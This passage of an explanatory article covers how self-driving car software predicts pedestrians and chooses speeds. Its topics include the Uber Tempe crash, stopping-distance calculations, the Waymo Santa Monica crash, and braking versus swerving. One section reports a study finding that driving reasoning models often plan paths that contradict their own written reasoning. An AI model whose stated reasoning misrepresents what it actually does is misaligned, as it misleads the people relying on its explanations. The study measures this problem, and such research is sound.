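Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the woman's speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

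At 1.5 seconds, the planner produced a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her. The software now classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the safety driver took over. Uber had introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it was concerned about false alarms. The software did not warn the safety driver when the delay began.

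When the second was up, the car was still doing about 40 mph. Uber had designed the system to brake as hard as it could only if that would prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. So 0.2 seconds before the impact, the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

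Full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact could have made a large difference. If the car had immediately slowed at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached the woman at roughly 17 mph. The actual speed would have been somewhat higher because brakes take a moment to build up force. Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase would have delayed full braking much more, because at 5 metres per second cubed it takes 1.4 seconds to reach.

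The best opportunity to brake came earlier, when the car detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 65 metres. The software could have done this without identifying her as a pedestrian, by detecting that something was moving towards the car's lane. Her changing label was also a reason for caution, much like disagreement within an ensemble. Detecting an unrecognised object helps only if the planner acts on it, and Uber's planner had little basis for doing so because the software kept forecasting that she would stay out of the way.

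A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* similarly argues that because forecasts depended on how the system labeled objects, the design left no room for a rule to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it was.

A pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block is also an ordinary event. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and that their training included such crossings. The software's design did not allow for this event, but Uber could have anticipated it.

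The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by a video she was streaming on her phone. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The driver had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided it or made it less severe. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its safety drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

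Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

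After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's motion history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing mid-block. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which event the software had to handle. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, which leaves more time to check a hazard before braking hard.

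A company can apply the lesson by adding a separate system that doesn't depend on the main software's labels and forecasts. Zoox describes something like this in a job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*. Its collision avoidance system runs in parallel with the main driving software and looks for imminent collisions in raw sensor data, using both geometric algorithms and neural networks. The advertisement gives no results. A company with such a system still has to decide when a predicted collision is credible enough to justify hard braking, as the 2024 motorcycle crash showed.

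### Models that reason about odd scenes

Since 2025, researchers have also put considerable effort into helping the car understand rare scenes. Vision-language models are neural networks that process images and text together. They learn partly from material unrelated to driving, so one might recognise a game of leapfrog even if no driving dataset contains one. It could then predict that the person crouching will stay still while the person behind jumps, whereas an "occupied, unknown" label includes no forecast.

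New datasets are designed to train and test such models on rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo, contains 4,021 segments (about 12 hours) of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of everyday driving. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) adds labels to Waymo's clips that mark which objects matter to the driving decision and explain why. *nuReasoning* (2026) is larger, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 111 hours. People checked its annotations, some of which cover what would happen if the situation were different.

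A sensible explanation is useful only if the car also drives sensibly. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests whether ten models do what they write in its rare driving scenarios. Each model writes out its reasoning and then plans a path, and the researchers compare the steering and acceleration described in the text with the planned path. In one example, a model correctly writes that part of its lane is closed and that it should slow down and steer left, but then plans to continue straight ahead at the same speed.

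The text and the path disagreed on at least one point in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. When they disagreed, the text usually described the better action. Carrying out the written actions with a simple model of vehicle motion improved the planning of eight of the ten models. The two exceptions were versions of Alpamayo, which planned the best paths. The newer version, Alpamayo 2, fully followed its written reasoning in only 14 percent of scenarios, and its paths were usually better than the actions it described.

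The researchers also prevented some models from using their written reasoning when planning. This made little difference, and Alpamayo 2's score rose slightly, from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10. The best reasoning models outperformed conventional driving networks on these scenes, but this result suggests that the written reasoning may not be why. They may be better in other ways or have learned from more useful data. A sensible explanation from one of these models is therefore weak evidence that the car will do the right thing.

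The study is a limited guide to handling stunts. It scores planned paths against recorded scenes in which other road users can't react to the model, so it can't test how a model handles a pedestrian who jumps out again when the car starts moving. The researchers did not select the scenarios for odd pedestrian behaviour, and the crashes used as reference cases are rear-end collisions and collisions with fixed objects such as signs and buildings. A model could do well on all the scenarios without having to predict what a leapfrogging pedestrian will do next.

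## How the car decides how much to slow down

A planner has to choose the car's speed before a pedestrian's next movement is clear. Slowing down gives the car more time to observe the pedestrian and shortens its stopping distance. But almost every city street has pedestrians, and a car that crawled past all of them would be of little use. The planner therefore needs a way to decide which possible movements to prepare for.

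### Stopping distance

A car travels some way before its brakes take effect and further while it slows down. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a constant deceleration a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared as example values for a self-driving car. The reaction time runs from the moment a person becomes visible to the moment the brakes act. The last column of the table shows the total if the car reacts in half a second.

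| Speed | Distance while reacting (1 s) | Distance while braking | Total | Total with a 0.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 6.0 m | 3.8 m |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 3.5 m | 10.2 m | 6.8 m |
| 20 mph | 8.9 m | 6.1 m | 15.1 m | 10.6 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 9.6 m | 20.8 m | 15.2 m |
| 30 mph | 13.4 m | 13.8 m | 27.2 m | 20.5 m |
| 40 mph | 17.9 m | 24.6 m | 42.5 m | 33.5 m |

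Doubling a car's speed from 20 to 40 mph doubles the distance it travels while reacting but quadruples its braking distance. Below about 29 mph, the car travels farther while reacting than while braking, so quick reactions are especially valuable in city traffic. The road surface can matter even more. Graubohm and colleagues note that deceleration can fall below 1 metre per second squared in winter, and at that rate a car going 20 mph needs at least 49 metres to stop.

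A small difference in a car's initial speed can make a large difference to its speed on impact. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car with a one-second reaction time. If the car is travelling at 25 mph when she steps out, it hits her at about 19 mph, compared with about 2 mph if it is travelling at 20 mph.

### Forecasts and worst cases

One way to choose a speed is to use a forecast that gives a probability to each path a person might take. A woman standing at the kerb might have a 97 percent chance of staying there and a 3 percent chance of stepping out in the next two seconds. The planner can then compare speeds by weighing possible harm against delay. In a much simplified form:

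cost(v) = p × harm(v) + delay(v)

Here p is the probability that she steps out, harm(v) is how bad the collision would be at speed v, and delay(v) is the time lost by driving at that speed. Harm and delay must be in the same units, so somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay an injury is worth.

In the example with the pedestrian 15 metres ahead, driving 30 metres at 20 mph instead of 25 takes about 0.7 seconds longer. Suppose the designers treat a collision at 19 mph as being as bad as a million seconds (about twelve days) of delay, and ignore the slight harm of a collision at 2 mph. The car should then slow down whenever the chance that she steps out is more than about 1 in 1.5 million.

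That is a problem because such a small probability is hard to check. A few hundred examples are enough to show whether events forecast at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, but testing a forecast of one in a million takes many millions of comparable pedestrians, and there are none for someone chasing a duck. A very low probability may simply mean that the training data contained nothing similar.

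The planner can avoid probabilities by considering every place the pedestrian could reach. If she can move at up to u metres per second, after t seconds she is somewhere within a circle of radius u × t around her starting point. The car stays safe if it can always either stop short of her possible path or get past before she arrives.

Allowing for any pedestrian to step into its path makes the car much more cautious. At 25 mph, a car takes about 1.9 seconds to cover the 20.8 metres it needs to stop, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. The car would have to slow down for everyone within 3 metres of its path, even people walking calmly along the sidewalk. If the planner allowed for jogging at 4 metres per second, the distance would be 7.4 metres, which would include most of the people on an ordinary street.

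Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty when they built the computer model of human drivers described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver considers many physically possible paths for another vehicle, so without further restriction it would have reason to take evasive action against cars that were only driving in the next lane. The researchers therefore had the model treat paths that break traffic norms as less likely, but relaxed this assumption once the other vehicle had started to break those norms.

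A planner could treat pedestrians in the same way. It could assume that a woman on the sidewalk will stay there, but drop the assumption if she runs towards the kerb or has already jumped out once. The car could then pass ordinary pedestrians at a normal speed and still drive cautiously near the man who hid behind a pole. This would not help with his first jump, because he had not yet done anything unusual.

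### What is reasonably foreseeable

Engineers have tried to write down which movements a car should prepare for. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS, described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), allows a car to make "reasonable assumptions" about other road users. For example, it can assume that the car in front will not brake harder than a set limit, and choose a safe following distance on that basis. RSS is primarily a way to determine who is responsible for a crash, as Graubohm and colleagues point out, so a car could follow the rules and still have crashes that better driving would prevent.

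The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, took up the idea in its standard 2846. IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists common situations and the assumptions developers have to consider in each. If a pedestrian is crossing the road, for instance, developers need an upper limit on her speed, how quickly she can change direction and how long she takes to respond. The association has since approved an amendment and published guidance on applying the standard.

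The overview of the standard gives these limits as symbols, so how much a car slows down depends heavily on the numbers a company fills in. A companion review of 30 technical documents reports average pedestrian speeds at crosswalks of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second, but one jaywalker reached 4.6, and the highest running speed was 12.4. In the 1.9 seconds that a car at 25 mph needs to cover its stopping distance, an average pedestrian would move about 3 metres, the jaywalker about 9 and the fastest runner about 23.

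IEEE's overview asks whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to suddenly jump sideways into the road. The implied answer seems to be no, which is right for most pedestrians. But people have jumped in front of robotaxis often enough that the behaviour arguably has a measurable rate, which would make it reasonably foreseeable under IEEE's definition. It is still far too rare to justify braking for everyone on the sidewalk.

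It is better to base the car's speed on what the particular person could foreseeably do. German law has a similar principle, according to Graubohm and colleagues. Drivers may trust others to obey the traffic rules only if they are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement, which excludes a child or a man staggering along the kerb.

If a planner underestimates the danger, it may have no time to correct the mistake, as happened with Uber's software in Tempe. If it overestimates the danger, the car drives too slowly or brakes needlessly. This does less harm each time, but it happens on nearly every street.

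### Hidden spaces behind parked vehicles

Sometimes the planner has no person to make a forecast about, only a gap between parked vehicles where a person might be. Graubohm and colleagues calculated how slowly a car would have to drive if it treated every such gap as if it contained someone about to cross. They rearranged the stopping distance formula to give the highest safe speed when the gap is s metres ahead:

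v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

With a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared, the limit is 15 mph at 10 metres from the gap, 9 mph at 5 metres and 2 mph at 1 metre. The limit applies only if a pedestrian could get in front of the car before it has passed. Someone hidden 1 metre from the car's path takes about 0.6 seconds to reach it at a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second. Leaving more room at the side lengthens that time, which helps considerably.

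The researchers simulated a narrow street where a car had to pass three parked recreational vehicles with 32.5 centimetres to spare. At a constant 30 km/h (19 mph), the trip took 16.8 seconds. When the car followed the formula, the trip took 29.1 seconds, with the car slowing to below walking pace at each parked vehicle. With extreme assumptions, including a sprinting pedestrian and black ice, the trip took 76 seconds, and the lowest speed limit was less than a centimetre per second.

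Even the 29-second version allowed only for walking pedestrians. Young children can run at about 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second), and a child can also run into the side of a stopped car. Graubohm and colleagues concluded that their formula was unsuitable for driving, and that developers should not decide on their own which of these collisions a car may fail to avoid.

A planner can be less strict by estimating how likely someone is to be in the gap. It can then choose a lower speed for a gap near a school at 8:30 in the morning than for the same gap at midnight. Better sensor positions help too. A rooftop sensor can see over the hood of a small parked car, and a sensor at the front corner can see around a large one earlier than the rooftop sensor can.

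Under RSS, a car is not responsible for colliding with a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden space if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian becomes visible and its average speed from then until the impact is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues observe that this may require driving below 10 km/h near hidden spaces, even though the RSS documents elsewhere describe very cautious driving around such spaces as too defensive.

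### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. The crash happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road.

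The robotaxi, a Jaguar I-Pace, had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane, to its left. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle and went round its front. She then ran or walked quickly into the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

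The robotaxi was going 17 mph. It braked but still hit her near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

Waymo stated in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked to less than 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car going 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

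On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given the school nearby, the drop-off time and the young pedestrians about. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA is also examining how the software is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to the speed limits there and what the car did after the impact. According to NHTSA, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later reported that she crossed through a queue at a stop sign.

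The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so 17 mph was legal at that point. The car could also have obeyed the 15 mph limit earlier, because speeding up from 15 to 17 mph over that distance takes an acceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared. But its low speed doesn't necessarily mean it was driving cautiously, since it had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up.

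The NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026 but has not named a probable cause. NHTSA's investigation had no reported result by November 2026, when *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) described a separate inquiry into whether a 2025 software recall had worked.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo did not name the model behind the 14 mph figure, but its description fits one it calls NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. NIEON is a reference driver model, a mathematical model of an attentive human driver used as a standard of comparison. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain how it works in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

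The model does not use one fixed reaction time for every situation. Analysts first decide what the driver would have expected, such as that a vehicle will yield. They mark the moment when the first evidence against that expectation appears, then the moment when the evidence is complete. The time between them is the ramp-up time. A statistical formula converts this into a response time, counted from the first surprising moment. For a driver closing in on a vehicle that brakes unexpectedly, Waymo's researchers fitted this line to 36 crashes and near-crashes:

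response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The simulated driver responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once, and after 1.1 seconds if the danger takes a second to become clear. Waymo uses different fits for other situations, so these numbers do not give the response time in Santa Monica. After responding, the simulated driver brakes increasingly hard, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds.

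This standard is demanding in some ways because, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, no real person is always attentive. They tested the model on 16 dangerous situations from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The model avoided 10 collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 12.

The 14 mph figure is still less certain than it looks. NIEON uses one response time for each situation, although attentive people's response times vary. Braking a tenth of a second sooner would have lowered the simulated driver's impact speed to about 12 mph, and braking a tenth of a second later would have raised it to about 16 mph. These figures assume constant braking at 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²). The result also depends on when the analysts judge the driver to be surprised. For example, a parent who drops off a child there every morning may half expect someone to run out from between the cars.

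A more serious limitation is that NIEON starts at whatever speed the self-driving car was going. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to separate avoiding a collision in an emergency from staying out of emergencies, which they say includes dealing with hidden spaces. In Santa Monica, the simulated human was presumably also doing 17 mph when the girl appeared, so the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

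### Reacting sooner and driving slower

Two calculations show how much reaction and speed each contributed. Both assume that the car braked at a constant 0.8 g and that its speed at impact was exactly 6 mph. In the first, the car and the simulated human driver both start at 17 mph.

- Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 7.85) = 3.2 metres.
- Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes (7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 7.85) = 1.2 metres.

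The car therefore began braking about 2 metres earlier than the simulated human. Waymo's claimed advantage over an attentive driver is thus about 0.27 seconds, the time the car takes to cover that distance at 17 mph. This was enough to lower the impact speed by 8 mph.

The second calculation keeps the braking distance at 3.2 metres and asks what starting speed would have let the car stop within it. The deceleration cancels out:

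√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The car could have stopped in time if it had been going about 1 mph slower. At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with about 35 centimetres to spare. The results barely change if braking force builds up gradually, as in NIEON. The time becomes 0.25 seconds, and the speed is still about 16 mph.

The second result is less certain than the first because it assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance from the car and ended up in the same place. A slower car would have reached the gap later, when she might have been somewhere else. She came from the left and was hit near the right headlight, so she had already crossed most of the car's width, and the extra time might have let her get clear.

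Lower speed can also make up for slower reactions. On the same assumptions, a driver who had noticed the school and slowed to 12 mph would have stopped in time even if he had braked 0.27 seconds later than the Waymo. So it makes sense for NHTSA to ask whether the car was cautious enough before it had to brake.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, similarly argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child appearing from between vehicles at drop-off time is not unusual, and that a careful driver would have adjusted to the risk. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

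Koopman is right that the 14 mph figure doesn't show whether the car was careful enough. But it is unclear how fast a careful driver would have gone. The car was already 8 mph below the limit, and 12 mph past a queue of cars may be slower than most parents drive. The argument for a lower speed there is that it would have caused little delay, since driving 50 metres at 12 mph instead of 17 adds less than three seconds.

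Simple numerical rules give odd results for this crash. RSS compares the average speeds of the car and the pedestrian. If the Waymo braked steadily, it averaged at least about 11.5 mph, or 5.1 metres per second, after the girl appeared. She was probably slower than that, so the car would probably be responsible under RSS. An EU regulation, as Graubohm and colleagues describe it, requires a fully automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden space. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a reduction of about 18 km/h, which falls short. A car that slowed from 30 to 17 mph would meet the requirement, even though it would hit the child much harder.

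A better standard would include the speed a careful driver chooses before anything happens. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model called ReD (Reference Driver), which it says can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency altogether. Schumann and colleagues, who did the research behind ReD, tested it on a vehicle ahead braking, an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane and a vehicle failing to yield at an intersection. None of the tests involved a pedestrian, so they provide little evidence about how fast a person should drive past a school. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers should be able to try it on such cases.

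### Stopping 13 feet from a toddler

A car that stops in time may still come closer than people are willing to accept. On 28 August 2026, a man was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley neighbourhood when his two-year-old daughter fell in the crosswalk. A Waymo that had been waiting at the stop sign was starting to move into the intersection, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026). The father rushed forward with the stroller to put himself between the car and the child. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away.

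The father believes his daughter could easily have been killed. Waymo disputes this, saying that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. He agrees that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

If Waymo's account is correct, the car had plenty of room. With a one-second reaction, a car moving at 5 mph needs about 2.6 metres to stop, and this one still had 4 metres left when it stopped. But the father could not know what the planner would do. He saw a driverless car set off towards a child lying in the road, and it was reasonable for him not to rely on a display.

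A planner designed only to avoid contact would treat this as a success. To leave a margin that people accept, it would also have to account for how the car's movements look to pedestrians, for example by making the car start later or stop farther back. Waiting at the stop sign until the father and daughter had reached the kerb would probably have delayed the car by a few seconds.

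## Why the car usually brakes instead of swerving

Even a car that slows down early will sometimes have a person in its path. The planner then has to brake, steer around the person or do both. In town, braking is usually the better choice. At low speeds it needs less distance than swerving, it helps wherever the person goes next, it keeps the car in space it has already checked, and it makes any collision less severe. All of these advantages have exceptions, and in some emergencies swerving is clearly better.

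### The distance each manoeuvre needs

The braking part of a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. The distance needed to steer aside grows only in proportion to speed, because moving sideways by a given amount takes the same time however fast the car is going. If v is the car's speed, s the size of the sidestep and a the sideways acceleration:

steering distance = v × √(2s / a)

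The car covers the same distance while reacting whether it brakes or swerves, so the comparison can ignore that distance. Suppose the car can brake at 0.8 g (7.85 metres per second squared) or move 2 metres aside by accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared. Moving aside takes 0.89 seconds at any speed.

| Speed | Distance to brake | Distance to steer aside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.0 m |
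| 20 mph | 5.1 m | 8.0 m |
| 30 mph | 11.5 m | 12.0 m |
| 40 mph | 20.4 m | 16.0 m |
| 50 mph | 31.8 m | 20.0 m |

The two distances are equal at about 31 mph, but this break-even speed depends heavily on how far the car has to move sideways. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the required gap between the centres of the car and the object as half their combined width plus a safety margin. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a person half a metre wide and a half-metre margin, the gap is 1.65 metres. If the person is already 0.65 metres to the left of the car's centreline, the car only has to move 1 metre to the right, and the break-even speed falls to 22 mph.

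The simple model makes steering look more effective than it is because it ignores the need to straighten up. At the end of the 2-metre sidestep, the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 metres per second. Stopping that sideways motion at the same rate would carry the car another 2 metres, and the total of 4 metres is more than a lane's width. If the car has to be travelling straight ahead again by the end of the 2-metre sidestep, the manoeuvre takes 1.26 seconds and the break-even speed rises to 44 mph.

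But the model also assumes that the car can't brake while it steers. In fact the two share the tyres' grip, roughly according to this rule:

√(braking² + steering²) ≤ grip limit

If tyre grip limits a car to 0.8 g, it can steer at 5 metres per second squared and still brake at about 6 metres per second squared, but a car already braking at the limit can't steer at all. Braking throughout the sidestep lowers the break-even speed from 44 mph back to about 33 mph, so the two corrections nearly cancel out.

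More detailed simulations give similar results. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues simulated a compact car making an emergency lane change within limits that a skilled driver could manage. Braking needed less distance than steering below 30 km/h (19 mph) but more above 60 km/h (37 mph), even when the car had to move 2 metres sideways. Between those speeds, the better choice depended on how far sideways the car had to move. Steering did especially badly at very low speeds because a car's front wheels can turn only so far.

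The simulated human driver that Schumann and colleagues built shows the same pattern when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, and at 34 mph its choice depends on the gap.

### When the person moves too

Braking depends much less than swerving does on predicting where a pedestrian will be about a second later, because a car that stops short of their path will miss them whichever way they go.

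Pedestrians in danger are hard to predict. Nie, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, had 22 volunteers cross a virtual road, where a car suddenly came at them. In 40 trials, the pedestrian stopped or stepped back 13 times, ran forward 9 times, stepped away at an angle twice, and walked on without noticing the car 16 times. Swerving behind the pedestrian would have worked in the 25 trials where they kept going, but it could have hit some of those who stopped or stepped back. Swerving in front could have hit some of those who kept going.

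People can also change direction while the car is swerving. In *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2021) found that volunteers took about a second to go from walking forward to backing away at the same speed, slightly longer than the 2-metre sidestep takes. By the end of the sidestep, a person who ran forward would be about 1.5 metres from where stepping back would have put them, so the car would need a lot of extra room to clear both positions.

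Esquer and colleagues tested a case in which a pedestrian runs out from the right at 8 km/h (5 mph) and the car swerves left, the same direction the pedestrian is moving. Steering failed to avoid the collision at any speed, while full braking avoided it at up to 40 km/h (25 mph). The test left little time for either manoeuvre because the system could not act until the pedestrian was within a metre of the car's path. The researchers chose this limit to prevent false alarms, since a person on foot can stop in about a metre.

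Braking can occasionally make a collision more likely. If a pedestrian is about to pass just behind the car, slowing down may keep the car in her way. The planner still needs to forecast her movement to recognise this case, but it is much less common than a person stepping out in front.

A stunt performer may deliberately move to stay in front of a swerving car. Suppose the man who jumped out at the Cybercab had tried this. If he noticed the swerve after 0.3 seconds and moved sideways at 2 metres per second, he would cover 1.2 metres before the car finished its 2-metre sidestep.

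*On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* (Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter, 2014) analyses this kind of chase mathematically. A pursuer that can change direction instantly tries to get within a set distance of an evader that can't turn more tightly than a set radius. Both move at constant speeds. A faster pursuer always succeeds, while an evader that is at least as fast can escape only from some starting positions.

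Once the pursuer is at the edge of the set distance, steering no longer affects whether he can close the gap. He can do so from any direction within an angle θ of straight ahead, where:

cos θ = −(pursuer's speed / evader's speed)

For a man running at 4 metres per second and a car going 25 mph, θ is about 111 degrees. That covers everything in front of the car and a little behind its sides.

The evader in this game can't brake, so the model suits ships and aircraft, which the researchers had in mind, better than cars. A car that brakes will soon be slower than the man, so he can reach it, but by then it will have stopped. Any contact counts as a defeat for the evader in the game, but the man's safety depends mostly on the car's speed at contact.

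### Space the car has already checked

A car that brakes in its lane stays on road that the planner was already monitoring. Swerving also requires the planner to account for what is in the next lane, in the bike lane or on the sidewalk, and what will be there a second or two later.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a swerve that injured a motorcyclist. A test driver in Mountain View took over from the driving system when a car on his left moved abruptly towards his lane. He steered into the lane on his right, where a motorcyclist had just moved to pass him, and his rear bumper hit the motorcycle. In Waymo's simulation of the event, the driving system slowed down and shifted slightly within its own lane, avoiding both vehicles.

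The crash is a better argument against swerving by people than by software, because the driver didn't see the motorcyclist and a self-driving car has sensors facing in every direction. But the car still has to find a safe path. When Schumann and colleagues simulated an oncoming car heading straight into the driver's lane, their model of a human driver crashed in 82 percent of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52 percent. A fast computer would therefore have an advantage over a person, but it would still have trouble choosing an escape route without knowing where the other car was going.

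### The speed of a collision

Braking also helps when it fails to prevent a collision. In Santa Monica, the Waymo robotaxi needed about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, assuming it braked at 0.8 g. If it had swerved without braking, accelerating sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it would have covered the same distance in 0.42 seconds and moved only about 0.4 metres to the side.

Steering right would have taken the car the way the girl was running, and steering left would have taken it towards the queue of vehicles she had come from. If the car had steered without braking, it could easily have hit her at 17 mph, with about eight times the energy it would have at 6 mph. Steering and braking together would have reduced the impact speed, but with less braking force than braking alone.

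### Crashes from behind

A car that brakes hard may be hit by the vehicle behind it, as happened to the Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco. This worry goes back to Google's early tests. In 2015, Government Technology reported that Google's cars had been in 14 minor accidents in more than 1.8 million miles, and that Google considered none of them the cars' fault. Urmson showed a video of one accident, in which a Google car stopped behind other stopped vehicles and the driver behind ran into it. This crash is poor evidence for the article's view that the cars' extra caution is a source of risk, because any car would have had to stop there.

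Newer data suggest that the problem is smaller than it looked. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless crashes through 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 40 percent lower, and its rate of rear-ending others was 91 percent lower. The 40 percent figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Waymo's true rate of being rear-ended could therefore be about the same as that of human drivers, but it is unlikely to be much higher.

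The study may also explain why people associate self-driving cars with being rear-ended. Being rear-ended by one other vehicle made up 20 percent of Waymo's crashes but only about 11 percent of the human drivers'. These crashes stand out because Waymo had so few of other types, even though they were probably less frequent per mile than they were for the human drivers.

The study doesn't separate out cases where a car brakes hard for a person, so the overall rate can't show how dangerous that is. A planner can brake less sharply if there is room, but if there isn't, hitting the pedestrian is usually still the greater danger.

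### When swerving is the better choice

Swerving is worth considering if the car can't stop in time and the planner can predict where the person will be. The car also needs space beside it that will stay clear, and enough grip to move into that space and straighten out. These conditions are easier to meet if the car only has to move over slightly. If they all hold, braking in a straight line may hit someone the car could have missed.

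*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) simulated a truck blocking a T-junction. The dry-road simulations covered 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision, at speeds from 19 to 45 mph. A planner that could steer avoided the truck in 81 percent of them, while emergency braking alone avoided it in 45 percent. Steering also cut the average impact speed from about 12 mph to 6 mph. Braking alone never avoided the truck above about 35 mph.

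The same simulations show where steering stops helping. With 0.7 seconds or less to the collision, no strategy succeeded more than 27 percent of the time. With one second left, the car couldn't avoid the truck at any speed on a road as slippery as ice. In a small set of runs with different gaps, swerving always worked when the gap was wide and never when it was narrow.

These results are only a rough guide to emergencies involving pedestrians, because a pedestrian, unlike a truck, can jump back out of the way or follow the car. The 81 percent figure also gives every combination of speed and warning time equal weight, although some are much more common on real roads than others.

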